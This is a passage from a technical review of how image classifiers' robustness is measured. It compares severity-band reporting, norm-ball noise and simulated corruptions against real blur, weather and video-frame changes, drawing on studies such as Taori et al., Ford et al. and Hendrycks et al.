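The last row adds the measured fact that at most 10% of tilts exceed 15 degrees. Failures occur only beyond 25 degrees, and the assumed shape requires at least as many tilts between 15 and 25 degrees as beyond 25. At most 5% of tilts can therefore cause failures, so the photograph just passes at 5% tolerance, even though nobody has measured the full distribution.

The guarantee depends on the assumption, so the 95.0% limit would no longer apply if a crooked mounting made large tilts more common than small ones. An engineer can check whether a camera is crooked, but it is hard to say what assumptions about a camera are built into a mixture fitted to 256 hidden numbers.

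### Reporting the score by severity

Benchmark publishers usually don't know where others will use the classifiers, so they can't measure a profile. They can report a separate score for each severity and let users supply the weights. PRBench similarly reports scores at four noise radii and, for one radius, at three tolerances.

For the rotation example, a report in bands could look like this. The user's weights are invented.

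| Size of the tilt | Score, angles equally likely within the band | Share of the user's images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 degrees | 100% | 60% |
| 10 to 20 degrees | 100% | 30% |
| 20 to 30 degrees | 50% | 8% |
| 30 to 35 degrees | 0% | 2% |

This user's estimated score is 60 + 30 + 4 + 0 = 94%. Weighting the four bands equally, as ImageNet-C does with its severity levels, would give 62.5%.

Each band's score still depends on how tilts are distributed within the band. The true score is 98% if all the user's tilts between 20 and 30 degrees are below 25, and 90% if they are all above 25, so the report can't show whether the photograph passes at 5% tolerance. Narrower bands in that range would settle it, if the user also knows how often tilts fall in each. Evaluators should use the narrowest bands where the score changes fastest.

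Separate tables for tilt, fog and blur also don't show how often these conditions occur together, and they miss failures that appear only in combination, like those in the CC-Cert tests of brightness and contrast. A table covering the combinations would need 125 cells for just five levels of each condition. Reweighting the results can't account for conditions that the test never included, such as those in generated images that a filter discarded.

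Reporting by severity takes almost no extra computation, because the evaluator has already run the classifier at each setting. Fitting a learned distribution takes longer. At the published speeds, 50 training passes on a single graphics card take about an hour for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and almost 13 hours for WideResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet. An operational profile may take months of recording, but it is the only one of the three that lets the evaluator estimate how often the classifier will fail in a particular place. If there are too few records for that, they may still support a simple assumption, such as the 90% limit on tilts, which the user can combine with the scores by severity.

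## Whether natural neighborhoods match real variation better than norm-ball noise

A photograph with simulated fog usually looks more like something a camera would record than a photograph with random noise on every pixel, but this doesn't show that fog gives a better measure of robustness. "Realistic" can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own evidence.

### Three claims about realism and one about prediction

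The coverage claim is that a neighborhood contains the changes that really happen to images, and the precision claim is that it contains little else. The frequency claim is that the perturbation distribution produces each change about as often as it occurs in use.

| Claim | Data that would test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Photographs of the same scene before and after a real change | Rotations of up to 5 degrees, for a camera that tilts by 10 |
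| Precision | A random sample of changed images, which people check for realism and correct labels | Edited street scenes with impossible shadows |
| Frequency | Records of conditions where the classifier will work | Five fog densities with equal weight, for a road where thick fog is rare |

A distribution with the right frequencies would also satisfy coverage and precision, because it would include every real change and never produce an unreal one. But a distribution can satisfy both and still have the wrong frequencies, as when a set of realistic fog images covers every kind of real fog but contains far too much thick fog.

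Most existing checks measure either coverage, as Wong and Kolter's necessary subset test does, or precision, as human reviews of generated images do. Wong and Kolter's sufficient likelihood test comes closer to measuring frequency, but it shows only that real changes aren't too improbable. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world, and concludes that training for robustness should preserve accuracy on clean images. That is sensible for training, but an evaluator who wants a failure probability still needs an operational profile.

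A separate claim is that classifiers with higher robustness scores are also more accurate on new real photographs. Researchers test this by measuring both for many classifiers and calculating the correlation. Even a strong correlation doesn't show that the scores are correct probabilities. If every classifier's real accuracy were 20 points below its score, the correlation would be 1, but every estimated failure probability would be 20 points too low.

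### Norm-ball noise under the same claims

The usual L-infinity ball, with a radius of 8/255, covers faint sensor noise and very slight changes in lighting, but little other real variation in photographs. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can turn a black pixel beside an edge white, a change of 255/255. Brightening the photograph by a tenth of the full scale changes every value by about 25/255. Both results fall outside the ball, and a ball wide enough to include the one-pixel shift would contain every possible image.

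Norm-ball noise has better precision. At a small radius, a random draw looks like a slightly noisy photograph and almost always keeps the original label. Generated images are less dependable, as the human checks for CNS-Bench showed.

An evaluator can measure directly how often sensor noise of a given size occurs. An engineer can photograph a motionless scene a few hundred times under constant light and record how much each pixel varies, which is far easier than recording a representative sample of fog. Gaussian noise is a common approximation to a camera sensor's electronic noise, but noise from the light itself depends on brightness, and the camera's processing can make the errors of neighboring pixels similar. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 has less physical basis. Rounding to whole brightness steps produces roughly uniform errors, but they are at most half a step, or 0.5/255.

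Gaussian noise is also easy to specify and reproduce because one number, the standard deviation, defines it, whereas a score on generated snow depends on the generator, the adapter and the filter. However, the way noisy images are stored can change the score. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network trained with Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C's heaviest Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when their program added the noise in memory but 10% accurate on the benchmark's published JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

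### What noise errors reveal about adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues also connect noise scores with worst-case robustness. Suppose a linear classifier's boundary lies at an L2 distance d from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image toward or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of pixels. If the classifier fails on a share μ of noisy images, then

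d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

For σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. If the classifier fails once in a million draws, the distance is still only 0.48. For the nearest error to be at a distance of 1, the failure rate would have to be about 10⁻²³, which is too low for any evaluator to confirm by sampling.

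Deep networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that this prediction was approximately right for most test images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. The largest deviation came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

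A noise test can therefore expose a false defense. Several published defenses for ImageNet seemed to stop attacks but only made gradients useless to the attacker, and none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The test can be wrong, since one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks without getting better at handling noise.

Training a model to resist noise doesn't reliably make it resist natural changes. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. The same training lowered accuracy under simulated fog from 60.0% to 54.0% and under reduced contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy at the strongest contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%.

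*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes adversarial robustness as a lower bound on robustness to some common corruptions. This bound applies to corruptions that stay inside the norm ball, but not to heavy fog or a strong loss of contrast, which fall far outside it.

### Separating robustness from clean accuracy

A robustness score measured over natural-looking changes may mostly reflect accuracy on clean images. In earlier experiments on faces, clean accuracy nearly determined latent robustness. If better classifiers do better on every test, any two tests will correlate, and the robustness score adds no information beyond clean accuracy.

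Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a way to remove this effect. They collected 204 ImageNet models and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on new images from clean accuracy, using only models with ordinary training. The line is straight on a logit scale:

logit β(x) = a + b · logit(x), with logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

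Here x is a model's clean accuracy and β(x) is its predicted accuracy on the new images. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on those images minus β(x).

For example, suppose the line predicts 70% accuracy on the new images for a model with 80% clean accuracy, and 82% for a model with 90%. If the first model gets 75% on the new images, its effective robustness is 5 points. If the second gets 76%, its effective robustness is −6 points, even though it is more accurate than the first on both sets.

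A training method can have positive effective robustness without being useful, because it may lower accuracy on both the original and the new images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a model's accuracy on the new images.

Among ordinary models, clean accuracy explained almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure (r² = 1.00). For ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds, r² was 0.95.

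### Corruptions and attacks as predictors

Taori and colleagues then asked whether effective robustness to artificial changes predicts effective robustness to natural ones. The artificial changes were 38 types of image corruption and a range of norm-ball attacks. The table gives the correlations for models with special training or extra data.

| New real images | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with norm-ball attack robustness |
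|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Corruptions are the better predictor in every row, although neither predicts well on the first two sets. Brightness and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with these shifts than other individual changes did, but no single change predicted them consistently. Models trained on brightness changes or blur did not gain substantial effective robustness on the new photographs.

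The table comes close to comparing natural neighborhoods with norm balls directly, but its norm-ball column measures worst-case robustness, so it doesn't show how predictive a probabilistic score for norm-ball noise would be.

The weak correlation for ImageNetV2 also has a statistical explanation. Even one of the main outliers was only 2.1 points above the line, and when models differ this little, sampling error in the test set can hide a real relationship. But such small differences also mean there was little robustness to predict.

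A model can be much more accurate under corruptions with little gain in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of altering training images, averaged 58.3% accuracy under corruptions, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.7 points higher, at −0.1 compared with −0.8.

These results are from 2020, and most of the models were trained only on ImageNet, unlike many current ones. Taori and colleagues found that more diverse training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, so the correlations could differ today.

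### Simulated blur and real blur

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet weren't made to contain fog, blur or noise, so they test corruption scores only indirectly. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested blur more directly. They collected 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry", then compared error rates on these images with error rates on ImageNet-C's four types of simulated blur.

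The table also includes their results for clean images and Gaussian noise. The noise column uses ImageNet-C's scale, on which AlexNet scores 100. All rows except the last are versions of ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean error | Gaussian noise (AlexNet = 100) | Simulated blur error | Real blur error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 80 | 65% | 58.7% |
| Ten times more training data | 22.4% | 61 | 59% | 54.8% |
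| Self-attention layers | 22.4% | 67 | 62% | 56.5% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 91 | 74% | 71.6% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 51 | 62% | 56.9% |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 66 | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 67 | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 49 | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 46 | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 21.7% | 73 | 58% | 54.3% |

Across the ten networks, simulated and real blur errors have a correlation of about 0.87. Clean accuracy could explain part of this, because the adversarially trained network has by far the highest error on both kinds of blur and twice the clean error of the others. Without that network, the correlation rises to 0.94. The remaining nine networks have similar clean errors, which correlate at only 0.25 with their real blur errors, so simulated blur adds information about real blur that clean accuracy doesn't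 provide.

In a small comparison across the same nine networks, errors under Gaussian noise had a correlation of 0.59 with real blur errors, well below the 0.94 for simulated blur, a natural change. The correlation was weaker for noise because training on speckle noise lowered the Gaussian noise figure from 80 to 51 but the real blur error by only 1.8 points, while AugMix helped much less with noise but lowered the real blur error by 4.3 points.

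This favors the natural neighborhood, though the evidence is weak. It comes from only nine related networks, each measured error on real blur has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a blur test has an obvious advantage in predicting blur. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is also stronger than the usual norm-ball noise and has no fixed maximum size.

Simulated blur was much better at ranking the networks than at estimating the size of an improvement. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error by 20 points on simulated blur but by 7 on real blur. The photographs also do not show how common blur is, since searching for "blurry" finds blurred images however rare they are.

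Hendrycks and colleagues call the agreement a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks and present it as evidence against Taori and colleagues' conclusion, but the two results are compatible. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix improved on real blur but hardly at all on ImageNetV2, because resistance to blur helps mainly when images are blurred.

Hendrycks and colleagues' own results on storefront photographs support this reading. Their ResNet-50, trained on storefronts from North America, had an error rate of 27.2% on new images from the same region and 56.7% on images from France. None of the four augmentation methods they tried lowered the error rate on French images by more than 1.3 percentage points. French storefronts differ in architecture and signs, which is a real change that corruption families don't cover, and more realistic blur would not eliminate the added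 error.

### Simulated and recorded weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. These networks label each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The researchers applied ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions, which include simulated weather, to Cityscapes images at severity 3 and compared the results with those on ACDC, a set of street scenes photographed in fog, rain and snow and at night.

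The performance metric was mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover together. It then averages these ratios across classes.

| Simulated change | Recorded condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fifteen corruptions | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
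| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

How realistic a simulated corruption looks is an unreliable guide to how well it predicts performance in real conditions. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog much better than simulated fog did, even though it overlays a photograph of ice crystals on the scene and does not look like fog. Simulated snow also predicted well, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow.

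The fog simulation ignores distance, which may partly explain the poor result for fog. The brightness result is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter, while night makes them darker. That result therefore doesn't show that simulating darkness can't work.

Agnihotri and colleagues' figures don't support their broad conclusion that researchers can rely on synthetic corruptions instead of collecting images in bad weather. An overall correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation in real performance unexplained, and a team choosing a network for foggy roads would learn little from the fog simulation. The main comparison also doesn't adjust for performance on clean images, so some of the agreement may only show that better networks do better in all conditions. That might explain the frost result too.

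*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern for the same two datasets in nearly identical words, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

### Choosing corruptions for better prediction

The choice of corruptions also affects how well an average score predicts robustness to natural distribution shifts. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six categories according to their overlap scores. One category contained mainly blurs, another lighting changes, and another spatial changes. They then generated thousands of random test sets from these categories.

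For each set, they measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost and correlated these losses with their losses on five collections of real images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, a set of sketches, a set of artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

More varied sets of corruptions were better predictors. Sets of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they came from two categories and 0.72 if they came from all six categories. With three corruptions from each category, the correlation was 0.75. For sets of twelve, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as the categories became less evenly represented.

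Laugros and colleagues tested two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, which had average correlations of 0.70 and 0.65. On ImageNetV2, both had correlations above 0.85, higher than those of the new sets.

These correlations are much higher than the ones Taori and colleagues found, probably in part because subtracting accuracy on corrupted images from clean accuracy doesn't fully control for differences in clean accuracy. A weak network has less accuracy to lose, and a network that guesses at random loses none on any test. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the clean accuracies were comparable, but their networks include a ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt trained on Instagram images, whose clean accuracies Taori and colleagues list as 76.1% and 84.2%.

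The clearest sign of this problem is on ImageNetV2, where the correlation with corruption robustness was only 0.24 after Taori and colleagues adjusted for clean accuracy. The two studies used different networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that clean accuracy accounts for much of the stronger correlation.

ImageNet-A is also an unusual target. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each additional point of clean accuracy brings at least 8 points. This sharp change occurs because the dataset's images were selected from those that one network misclassified. A corruption score that correlates with ImageNet-A accuracy may therefore partly predict whether a network's clean accuracy is above or below ResNet-50's.

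### Neighboring video frames

Video provides real neighborhoods without simulation, because the camera moves slightly, the object turns and the light shifts between frames. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, the two video datasets in Taori and colleagues' study, contain groups of neighboring frames that look similar to people. A classifier gets credit for a group only if it correctly labels the chosen frame and all of its neighbors (up to 20), so the test measures worst-case robustness over recorded changes.

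Models adversarially trained against norm-ball attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust, while most other training methods gave no benefit. Robustness to norm-ball attacks also correlated more strongly with these results than any other artificial measure did. Small pixel changes seem to have something in common with the differences between neighboring video frames, even though camera movement usually takes an image out of the norm ball.

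The gain was rarely useful in practice. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 lost less accuracy between the chosen frame and its neighbors than the ordinary network did, but they were less accurate on the chosen frame to begin with. On the worst frames, they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points less accurate on YTBB-Robust. A large EfficientNet trained with 300 million additional images had both high accuracy and effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two datasets, respectively.

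An evaluator could turn such recordings into a probabilistic robustness score by averaging over the neighboring frames instead of using only the worst one. The changes would be real. If the footage came from the classifier's own camera, short-term movements would also occur at their natural frequency. The evaluator would have to include the frames that look different from the rest, which the two video sets leave out, and check their labels, because an object can leave the picture. Fog, snow and changes of season would still require recordings over many months.
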